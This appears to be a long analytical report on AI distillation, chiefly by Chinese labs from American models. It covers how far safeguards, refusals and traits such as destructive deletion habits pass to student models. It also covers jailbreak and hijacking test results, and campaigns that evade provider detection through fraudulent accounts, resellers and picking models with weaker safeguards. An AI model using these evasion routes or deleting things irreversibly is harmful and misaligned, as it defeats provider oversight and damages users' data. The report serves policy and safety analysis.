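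A limited number of examples can cover a narrow skill fairly well, which explains how the 6,000 factual questions from 2023 could succeed where a much larger collection of general conversations failed. Most of the impressive results since then are also in narrow areas, namely mathematics and programming. They are weak evidence about tasks that depend on obscure facts or on judgment that can't be checked automatically.

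A stronger teacher does not always help. When the web-agent researchers let their teacher reason at greater length, the student's success rate fell to 24.4%. They suspect that more of the teacher's reasoning was hidden and less of it appeared in the text the student learned from. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found something similar in pre-training. With a teacher of 8 billion weights, the student improved most, by 4.3%, when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, and by only 2.8% when it had trained on 300 billion. A distiller may therefore gain more from a model that suits its student than from the most capable one on sale.

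### How far distillation explains Chinese progress

Public debate centers on whether Chinese companies stay close to American ones by distilling their models. Laboratory experiments with small student models do not settle this question. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, but a lag that short could have several causes.

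CNAS regards the gains as strategic, arguing that Chinese developers can take larger steps with each generation of models they distill, and that using American computers to produce the answers frees scarce Chinese chips for other work. Its evidence is mostly indirect. Well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market run elaborate campaigns to get these answers, and CNAS writes that if the campaigns were not helping, "it would be a remarkable strategic error." It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, urging Chinese companies to "break free from their reliance on shortcuts," and notes that China's industry for supplying expert-made training data is relatively undeveloped.

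The companies' behavior suggests that they expect to gain more than they spend. But if a training set as large as R1's costs a few hundred thousand dollars at list prices, even a modest improvement would justify the expense and the added trouble of avoiding detection.

Lambert calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A laboratory can get a massive boost in an area where it has no training pipeline of its own, and a much smaller one elsewhere. He judged DeepSeek's campaign, one of those Anthropic reported in February 2026, too small to have a real effect on its next model, but thought those of Moonshot AI and MiniMax could meaningfully improve post-training. He still would not call distillation a crucial factor.

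In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert describes bought reasoning as a way to get started in a new domain. His example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A Chinese laboratory could collect a frontier model's solutions to similar problems for an initial round of fine-tuning, but it would then have to spend a long time generating and filtering more data, and then do extensive reinforcement learning. He expects distillation to account for less of the final result as laboratories put more into reinforcement learning.

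Lambert was replying to the technology writer Ben Thompson, who had claimed that distillation now takes place during reinforcement learning and is becoming more important. CNAS likewise lists grading the student's attempts among the main uses of American models. Lambert answers that model graders are messy and that the strongest models cost too much to use as graders. The growth of reinforcement learning makes access to an American model more valuable if the model can grade millions of attempts reliably and affordably. Otherwise, distillers will have to rely increasingly on their own work.

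Beren, a blogger who works at the AI company Zyphra, goes further than Lambert. He thinks the big gains in ability come from reinforcement learning, and that distilled data mostly provides a "cold start", enough initial skill for the student to begin earning rewards. A developer without a teacher could have its model attempt each problem many times and train it on the successes. This works but takes more computing power. In his experience, the harder problems are building varied practice tasks and graders that the model can't fool, and bought reasoning traces don't solve those.

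Beren also argues that American companies distill, in a sense, because they pay human experts to write out solutions. He says Chinese companies could hire their own experts but use models because they are cheaper. He acknowledges that Zyphra distills for the same reason, so he has a stake in the argument but also some direct knowledge of the practice.

DeepSeek's results partly support him. R1-Zero, trained from a huge base model without worked solutions to imitate, came within two points of R1 on AIME but was much weaker in some other respects, scoring 50.0% on LiveCodeBench against R1's 65.9%. Such results might also be partly due to reasoning traces in the base model's pre-training text. To rule that out, DeepSeek repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, released in August 2024, before o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

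The numbers look very different for a smaller developer. A 32-billion-weight model scored 47.0% on AIME after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when fine-tuned on R1's samples instead. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve a 7-billion-weight model's AIME score. A laboratory with a huge base model and the chips for reinforcement learning may need a teacher least. A group with a mid-sized open-weight model and little computing power has more to gain, although such groups get little attention in the argument over Chinese progress.

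Toner told the Senate that several other factors, both legitimate and illegitimate, matter at least as much to Chinese progress as distillation. She stressed that Chinese scientists and engineers are innovative. She thinks distillation clearly helps, but says public information does not show how much. Epoch AI's estimate fits her view fairly well, since a severalfold saving would be a serious advantage, but the recipient would still have to do most of the work.

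#### Why nobody can measure it directly

The obvious way to measure how much a Chinese model gains from distillation would be to train it twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains that outside analysts have none of the materials they would need. The developer holds the baseline model and the rest of the training data, and records of the distilled answers are scattered among the American companies that served them. Two matched full-scale runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and distillers might well be using different methods by the time the runs finished.

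Comparing finished models doesn't show how much of their ability came from distillation. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, than on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. This could be because programming skill is easier to distill or because companies with limited resources concentrate on skills they can sell, and the scores would be the same either way.

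Even a perfect experiment would not settle the whole dispute, because the participants make different comparisons. CNAS compares how fast Chinese developers advance with distillation to how fast they would advance independently. Beren asks what would happen if they lost access, and assumes that they would replace the missing answers with their own models' attempts or with paid experts. The benefit could be large by the first comparison and modest by the second. Matched training runs that only left out the distilled data would not measure how well the replacements worked.

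### Can a distilled model match its teacher?

The White House memorandum of April 2026 asserts that models made by unauthorized distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original." Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day with a counterexample from cybersecurity. He and his colleagues test models on ten scenarios built from software flaws they found themselves, including one that let an intruder take over accounts at a major American bank. The model has to find and exploit the flaw on its own. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, the model it was allegedly distilled from.

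The flaws were not public, so the developer could hardly have trained GLM-5.1 for this test, which makes the result better evidence than a high score on a well-known benchmark. But it is a single private test with only ten scenarios, and the distillation is only alleged. If Opus declined some of the hacking tasks, its score would understate its skill. Lebovic reports that two newer American models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, outperformed GLM-5.1.

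A student can outperform its teacher, because its developer can add other data and reinforcement learning, and the teacher's answers don't limit what those contribute. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. If GLM-5.1 did learn from Opus, it recovered more than 100% of the gap on Lebovic's test, but that figure would include whatever Zhipu AI added itself.

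The memorandum's claim holds up better as a statement about overall performance. The LessWrong post *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model* expresses a strong suspicion that GLM-5.2, the successor to GLM-5.1, was heavily distilled from Claude Opus. On familiar benchmarks that a developer might target, GLM-5.2 performed at about the level of Opus 4.7. It did worse on tests that are harder to target, ranking 16th on WeirdML, behind several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini.

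## Whether dangerous knowledge and safeguards come across

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, it warned that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely to retain" the original model's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread without many of their protections. This warning contains two claims, that the student model gains dangerous abilities and that it loses the teacher's safeguards. Either could be true without the other. A student might answer every question about pathogens but get most of the answers wrong, or it might become very capable and still refuse dangerous requests.

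### Why a teacher that refuses can still pass on skill

Refusal training changes which requests a model answers, but it isn't meant to make the model worse at other tasks. A frontier model that declines to help with an attack will still plan a long project, check a calculation or find the fault in a program for anyone who pays. A student model can learn these skills from harmless answers, and the skills are useful for many purposes. For example, reading network code to repair it takes much the same ability as reading it to break in. Whether the student declines the requests that its teacher would have declined is a separate question.

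An open-weight student has usually also learned a good deal of science in pre-training, some of which it uses poorly. If fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already knows, as Gudibande and colleagues argued, better reasoning could make that knowledge more useful even if the teacher never stated a dangerous fact. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student closed about 40% of the gap between its base model and an unrestricted frontier model in an evaluation of hazardous chemistry. This relative measure does not show how much either model would help someone in practice.

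### When a suppressed ability stays behind

Distillation can also fail to transfer an ability. Unlearning is training intended to remove a particular ability from a finished model, but it usually only hides the ability, and a little further training brings it back. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that the removal lasts much better if developers distill the model into a new network after unlearning.

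In one experiment, researchers pre-trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, then suppressed its Korean. They used this model as the teacher for a network of the same design that started from random weights. The student learned English. When they then trained both models on Korean, the teacher recovered it quickly, while the student learned it much more slowly. In some cases, the student was almost as slow as a model that had never seen Korean. They got broadly similar results in arithmetic, where they suppressed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

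Another of their experiments helps explain this. They took a model trained on both English and Korean and trained it to imitate one trained only on English, until the two models' outputs matched almost perfectly. The imitating model's outputs then showed no knowledge of Korean, but it relearned Korean far faster than the model it imitated. A network that started from random weights and was trained to imitate the same model had no such advantage. The ability had evidently survived in the old weights even though it no longer showed in the outputs.

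Lee and colleagues could also vary the starting point by degrees, by mixing random noise into the suppressed model's weights before distilling:

starting weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × noise

α sets how much of the old model the noise replaces, and β sets the scale of the noise. At α = 0, the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher. As the researchers raised α from 0.1 to 0.8, the suppressed ability became harder to restore, but repairing the damaged student took more computation. With α at 0.25, the method also made Google's Gemma-2-2B slower to relearn hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell by nearly 5%, which the researchers attribute to distilling on too little text.

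Outside distillers are in almost the opposite position because they start from a base model that already contains a great deal of knowledge. Training it on teacher outputs that omit pathogens doesn't remove what it learned about them in pretraining.

The teachers also differ. Lee and colleagues' teacher had largely stopped showing the suppressed ability, and an English answer reveals very little Korean. A commercial model that refuses dangerous requests still has the underlying skill and uses it in ordinary technical answers. Lee and colleagues also trained their students on the teacher's full output probabilities, which API customers don't get. Their method could help a developer that removes dangerous knowledge from a model before distilling it into a smaller one, but it offers little protection when someone else does the distilling.

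### Traits that pass through unrelated text

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. In one example, they instructed a teacher model to love cats, asked it to continue lists of random numbers, and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on the remaining replies became more likely to name the cat as its favorite animal, even though the instruction was not in its training data. The effect appeared mainly when the student and teacher were built from the same starting model.

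One proposed explanation is that the same weights affect many behaviors, so making a model favor cats also slightly changes which digits it tends to choose. A student with the same starting weights can match those digits by changing in the same way, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, those digits may have no connection to cats.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is fragile. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on the rank. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million, LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers. The preference for cats passed on most strongly at rank 8, and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers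 trained all the weights.

The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training, which identified the model as Qwen. The share fell to 19.9% when the prompt identified it as ChatGPT instead, and to 12.9% with no system prompt.

#### Weakened refusals and destructive habits

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, tested whether weakened refusals could pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for wolves. They weakened the refusals of two small chat models to varying degrees, had these teachers answer harmless prompts, and trained fresh copies of the same models on the answers. They then gave teachers and students 100 harmful requests.

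| Model | Teacher's refusals | Teacher complied | Student complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Intact | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B | Most weakened | 97% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Intact | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Most weakened | 92% | 60% |

Transfer here means the rise in the student's compliance divided by the rise in the teacher's. For Qwen, the student's compliance rose from 6% to 60% and the teacher's from 4% to 92%, so transfer was 61%. For Llama, it was 32%. When the Llama teacher's safeguards were weakened less, so that it complied with 45% of requests, the student complied with only 5%.

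Students of teachers with intact safeguards stayed almost as safe as their teachers. But these students started as copies of models that already refused harmful requests, so the result shows only that refusals can survive training on harmless answers, not that the students learned to refuse from those answers.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) extended the idea to agents, models that carry out tasks by using software tools. The teacher tended to delete files and accounts when it could have archived or suspended them. The researchers collected its plans for tasks that called for no deletion, threw out every plan that mentioned anything destructive, and trained students on the rest. When the students could investigate before acting, they still irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of their attempts, compared with 6.4% for the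 model without this training.

Some of that increase came from fine-tuning in general. A control student, whose teacher had learned from the same tasks with reversible actions, destroyed something in 11.2% of attempts. Results also varied widely between training runs. In a simpler test that only required choosing an action, students from three runs of the same experiment chose the destructive one 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of the time. The students nearly always obeyed explicit instructions not to delete.

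#### Transfer between different models

People who distill a commercial model usually start from a different base model than the teacher's, so *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) may be closer to their situation. Tang and Yen made two versions of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other less willing. Both versions answered the same science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only correct answers, and the data contained no harmful requests or refusals. They trained students built from several other models on each set of answers, then tested them in management scenarios where reaching a goal risked hurting someone.

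An IBM Granite model avoided the harmful choice in 51.5% of scenarios after learning from the cautious teacher, and in 28.1% after learning from the other teacher. For a smaller, older Qwen model, the figures were 58.7% and 31.0%. When Tang and Yen repeated the experiment with a teacher from Mistral, the effect was weaker, and the Granite students hardly differed from each other.

The researchers traced part of the effect to the roughly 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. Many of these were ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving those tokens out of training reduced the difference between the Granite students from 23.5 percentage points to 9.5, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect. A distiller who inspects the training text is therefore unlikely to notice such a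 trait, and even less likely to remove it.

Tang and Yen found no consistent effect on refusals, but their two teachers complied with harmful requests at nearly the same rate (5.5% and 5.0% on HarmBench, a standard set of such requests). The experiment could therefore hardly show whether refusal passes from teacher to student.

The experiments on refusals and deletion relied on LoRA, and Tang and Yen also describe their trained students as adapters, a term for small additions like those LoRA trains. A large laboratory that trains all of a model's weights might see a weaker effect, but a small group with rented chips is more likely to use LoRA. If attitudes pass from teacher to student in ordinary distillation, learning from a cautious American model should make the student somewhat more cautious, which is the opposite of losing safeguards. But weighing harm against a business goal is quite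 different from recognising and refusing a dangerous scientific question.

### What tests of Chinese models show

Anthropic is clearly right that distillation doesn't transfer the filters and account monitoring outside a model, since a student model can't learn them from its answers. Whether refusals are lost is less certain, but there are good reasons to expect some loss. A training set of mostly mathematics and code contains few examples of declining a harmful request, and a distiller who has paid for answers has every reason to discard refusals. Tang and Yen also cite earlier research in which harmless fine-tuning weakened a model's existing refusals.

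In 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek responded to 94% of malicious prompts under jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get around a model's refusals, compared with 8% for American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models.

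CAISI also tested how easily outsiders could use malicious instructions to divert the models from a user's task. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that even the most secure DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow these instructions. A model could do badly on this test and still refuse a plain request for dangerous help.

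The difference under jailbreaking is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of distillation. TechRepublic reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally, which was straightforward for DeepSeek's models and OpenAI's gpt-oss because their weights are open. But the comparison also included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, whose weights are not public. If filters on the providers' servers helped those two models, part of the difference comes from safeguards that no downloaded model has. R1, which was also tested, learned from the traces of DeepSeek's own earlier model, so its weak resistance to jailbreaking is little evidence of what happens to safeguards when a model is distilled from an American one.

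The newer models from Zhipu AI and Moonshot AI are better test cases because observers suspect both companies of distilling Claude. CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, and that its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). In tests by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits and carry out offensive operations.

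Both results fit Anthropic's claim. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. Some observers suspect that GLM-5.2 was heavily distilled from Claude, so it would be unlikely to do best if distillation from Claude were the main cause of weak safeguards. The comparison is rough, because nobody outside these companies knows how much each model learned from Claude, and Zhipu may have put more work into safety.

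### Distillation or the developer's own choices

A developer can add refusal training after distillation. Tang and Yen tried this with preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and rewards it for favoring the better one. A Granite student complied with 9% of HarmBench requests before this training and 0.5% afterwards. A Qwen student went from 21% to 7%. Both kept nearly all their skill on science questions they had not seen in training. The two students had learned from the same teacher, so the difference between 9% and 21% before preference training suggests that the base model strongly influences how often a student refuses.

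But safety training can fail. When Tang and Yen fine-tuned the students directly on safety data instead, compliance rose to 60% or more and science scores fell sharply. Even with the successful method, students of a harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the ordinary teacher. A developer that wanted a safe student would need to choose its methods carefully and test the result, and some inherited attitudes might remain.

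DeepSeek has shown that it can restrict its models when it wants to. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to write acceptable replacements for politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Axios reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as American ones on a set of politically sensitive questions. A company that can train its models to avoid questions about dissidents can probably train them to avoid some dangerous questions too. Whether it does so well enough depends on its priorities, skill and the rules it works under.

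Distillation could still contribute to weak safeguards indirectly. A laboratory that uses a teacher model to reach a dangerous level of ability sooner may do so before it has built the tests and safety teams that more advanced developers have. The laboratory would be responsible for its weak safeguards, but distillation would have made the problem arise earlier.

Refusals offer limited protection in open-weight models anyway, because users can remove them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) compared how much dangerous capability Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models showed with and without their safeguards. The difference grew with model size, from half a billion to 405 billion weights, because larger models have more dangerous capability for the safeguards to suppress. This weakness affects open-weight models whether or not they were distilled from another developer's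 model, since Meta pre-trained the largest Llama models itself.

Refusals still stop casual users who download a model and run it unmodified. They matter more when a company offers a distilled model only through its own API, where users can't train them away. Anthropic's claim therefore needs a distinction between a newly distilled model, which lacks the teacher's outer safeguards and perhaps has weaker refusals, and the model users eventually receive, which depends on its developer's later work.

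In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) argues that policymakers know too little about distillation's effects to justify sweeping restrictions. He proposes that CAISI study whether distillation improves dangerous capabilities, whether it transfers or strips safeguards, and whether existing open-weight models already offer the same help. One useful experiment would be to train copies of the same base model on answers from teachers with very different refusal rates, then give every copy identical safety training.

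### What text can carry

The risk also depends on the kind of ability being distilled. The experiments in mathematics showed that a model can learn reasoning unusually well from another model's text. Refusals do little to prevent this, since a provider can't decline every request for careful reasoning.

Text can state a fact completely, but a student model learns only the facts that appear in its training data, and a small model may not retain many of them. A teacher that never outputs a dangerous fact can't pass it on directly, but the student may already have it from pre-training, or a user may supply it, as *Deep Ignorance* did for its filtered models.

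Hands-on know-how is much harder to convey. A written protocol can describe a laboratory technique without giving the reader the practice needed to carry it out or to notice when it is going subtly wrong. This limits the teacher as much as the student, since both learned about laboratory work mostly from text. Distillation may pass on advice about solving practical problems, but not experience that the teacher lacks.

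Unlike laboratory work in biology, cyber work takes place on computers, so an agent can try a command, read the system's response and correct its mistakes without anyone doing physical work. Transcripts of this process can teach a student model to use tools and break up a long task. Each transcript records only one path through one system, so the student model also needs practice in responding to the unexpected. A developer can provide that practice through reinforcement learning, because a program can often check whether an attack in a test environment succeeded. Refusals by the teacher model are therefore less of an obstacle than in biology, where checking an answer may require a laboratory.

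Kimi K3's results give some idea of how capable a suspected student model is at cyberattacks. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so the step counts are not proportional to skill. The British and American institutes judged Kimi K3 "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

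The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why the model is behind on cyber exploits. That is plausible, because Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted programming and tool use, and American models are designed to refuse malicious cyber work. Moonshot could therefore have collected many examples of programming and tool use but few of attacks. A shortage of chips for reinforcement learning could also explain the gap. In Lebovic's small private test, GLM-5.1 beat its alleged teacher at finding and exploiting flaws, so a student model may not always be weaker at this kind of work.

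## Distillation campaigns reported since 2024

Most of what the public knows about Chinese companies distilling American models comes from the American companies, which compete with the companies they accuse. The American companies can see the prompts, accounts and payments on their own services and outsiders cannot, so their reports are well informed but hard to check. The reliability of these reports depends heavily on how each company traced its traffic to a particular laboratory.

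### The first disclosures

OpenAI began raising concerns about distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a letter to the House select committee on China on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to Bloomberg's account in Taipei Times (2026). According to Reuters' account in The News, OpenAI said it had seen accounts associated with DeepSeek employees reach its models through outside services that hid where the requests came from, and that employees had written code to collect answers automatically. The accusation rests on OpenAI's own identification of those accounts. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters.

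Early in 2026, Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks and told Gemini which language to reason in, so Google inferred that the senders wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attack in real time and protected the model's internal reasoning. According to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*, Google attributed the extraction attempts it blocked during 2025 to private companies and researchers around the world, rather than to organized hacking groups, which governments often back. These suspects are more varied than the Chinese laboratories that dominate the public debate.

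On February 23, Anthropic published the first detailed counts, reporting over 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, matching observations by industry partners. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff.

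Anthropic also compared the timing of the MiniMax traffic with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also often switch to new models, so the switch is weak evidence by itself. The links to named employees are stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published the records behind them.

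By April, xAI had made similar accusations, according to written testimony to the House committee by Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute.

### Larger numbers from June onward

In a June letter to American lawmakers, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of using more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, Lawfare reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covered seven Chinese companies and gave much larger counts for some of them.

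| Company | Exchanges in Anthropic's February report | Exchanges in its September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not included | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu AI | not included | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | not included | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
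| MiniMax | 13 million | no count | |
| SenseTime | not included | no count | |

The June and September counts for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. If both are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place between June 6 and the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. That fits the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reports. The September count might also be higher because Anthropic traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

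DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total. Lambert used the February figure when he judged DeepSeek's campaign too small to have a real effect on its next model, so his judgment doesn't cover the later traffic.

However, an exchange doesn't always become a training example. According to Anthropic, Zhipu made over 3 million exchanges in ten days of June and used most of them to clean material it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed requests from their own customers to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but the totals don't show how many.

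*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP combined Anthropic's February and June figures, leaving out the larger September ones, and did not make its own measurement. It describes the figures it used as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

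### The American government's advisory

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (called Z.AI abroad). The agencies write that these companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness."

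The advisory matters because the agencies can draw on intelligence and on reports from several providers. But for DeepSeek they list only teacher models and skills, without account or traffic evidence of the kind that Anthropic describes, and the list does not fit the dates they give. They state that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. Most of the listed teachers did not exist yet:

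| Teacher on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, 2024 | yes | yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | no | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | spring 2025 | no | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | no | yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | no | barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | no | no |

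The two remaining entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't exactly match any OpenAI product. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. The list would then make more sense, though the stated period would still end too early. That reading would also explain little about how DeepSeek made the original R1, which the agencies specifically describe as a product of distillation.

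NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, in which Zhipu abandoned an attempt on Fable. The agencies may have evidence that Anthropic lacked or did not publish. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's teachers, an open-weight model that Moonshot could use without evading a ban.

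The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is "the critical core" of these companies' AI development, a stronger conclusion than most outside analysts draw. But a company can run a large campaign to improve one part of its training, and traffic on American servers isn't a measure of how much work the company did itself. SCSP more cautiously recognizes Chinese engineering gains and warns that converging benchmark scores can't be used to separate those gains from the effects of distillation.

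### Resellers, shared accounts and secondhand conversations

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. Chinese companies reach it mainly through resellers, often called transfer stations, which hide customers' identities by sending requests from their own accounts. The resellers maintain large pools of accounts, many opened with false identities or stolen payment details. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

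Spreading traffic across many accounts makes a campaign less conspicuous. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate that an ordinary automated program might also produce. Anthropic looks for similar prompts across many accounts because each prompt can appear harmless on its own.

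Resellers also complicate attribution. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi passing through some accounts in a pool that Alibaba used. An investigator who assigned a whole pool to one company could therefore blame it for another's traffic. SCSP also points out that using a transfer station does not prove that a customer is distilling. Many customers may want to use a model that its provider does not sell where they live.

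Some companies obtain other people's conversations with the American model instead of querying it themselves. Anthropic says that SenseTime's training data included conversations with Claude bought from outside vendors, and that the original users had reached Claude through intermediaries that recorded what they wrote. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own reselling business through a shell company, probably to collect such conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this trade a more elusive problem than direct attacks. The requests come from people doing real work, so they need not look suspicious to the provider, and counts of suspicious exchanges will miss such purchases.

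### How much text the campaigns collected

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of the amount of text, since an exchange can be a single sentence or a long programming session. Lambert estimated that the three campaigns in Anthropic's February report produced between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, an average of about 9,400 to 25,000 tokens for each of the 16 million exchanges.

If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of typical length, they contained between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens. That is less than R1's fine-tuning set, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens and DeepSeek's own average implies was 4.3 billion. The exchanges could still have been useful, especially for grading, where a short answer from Claude can help the distiller more than a long one.

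The same calculation gives a very different result for July, when 12.1 million exchanges would contain between 113 billion and 303 billion tokens. The assumed lengths may be too long, because DeepSeek was relaying customers' requests by then. The federal agencies refer to billions of tokens and millions of exchanges, which, if meant literally, suggests closer to 1,000 tokens per exchange. Even at that length, DeepSeek's two weeks of traffic would total 12.1 billion tokens, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for R1's set.

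For Alibaba, 151 million exchanges would contain about 150 billion tokens at the low rate and 1.4 trillion to 3.8 trillion at Lambert's. The highest figure is about a quarter of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Much of this text would have been little use for training, because programming requests often include long passages of code that the sender already has.

### What the distillers asked for

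The campaigns concentrated on commercially valuable skills. Anthropic lists coding, data analysis, logical reasoning, tool use and long agent tasks as targets. Moonshot also targeted computer vision and agents that operate a computer. The NSA, CISA and FBI add legal work, creative writing, mathematics, customer service and image creation. Several companies tried to obtain the reasoning traces that American providers hide.

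Companies repeatedly used Claude to grade outputs. In the earlier campaign, DeepSeek had Claude mark answers against a list of criteria for use in reinforcement learning. Zhipu later had it judge outputs, filter training data and write new tasks. Some companies also used Claude for engineering. Anthropic reports that Alibaba had it help build practice environments for reinforcement learning and research new model designs, while SenseTime had it write the distillation software and monitor training runs. This work can improve a laboratory's methods even if none of Claude's answers are used as training data.

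#### Cyberattack and biology

The clearest report of distillers seeking a dangerous capability concerns Zhipu. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of software flaws into capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve hidden text. They first tried Claude Fable 5 but gave up because its cyber safeguards spoiled the results. They then collected solutions from another American company's leading model and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. According to Anthropic, the researchers chose those two models because they considered the safeguards weaker.

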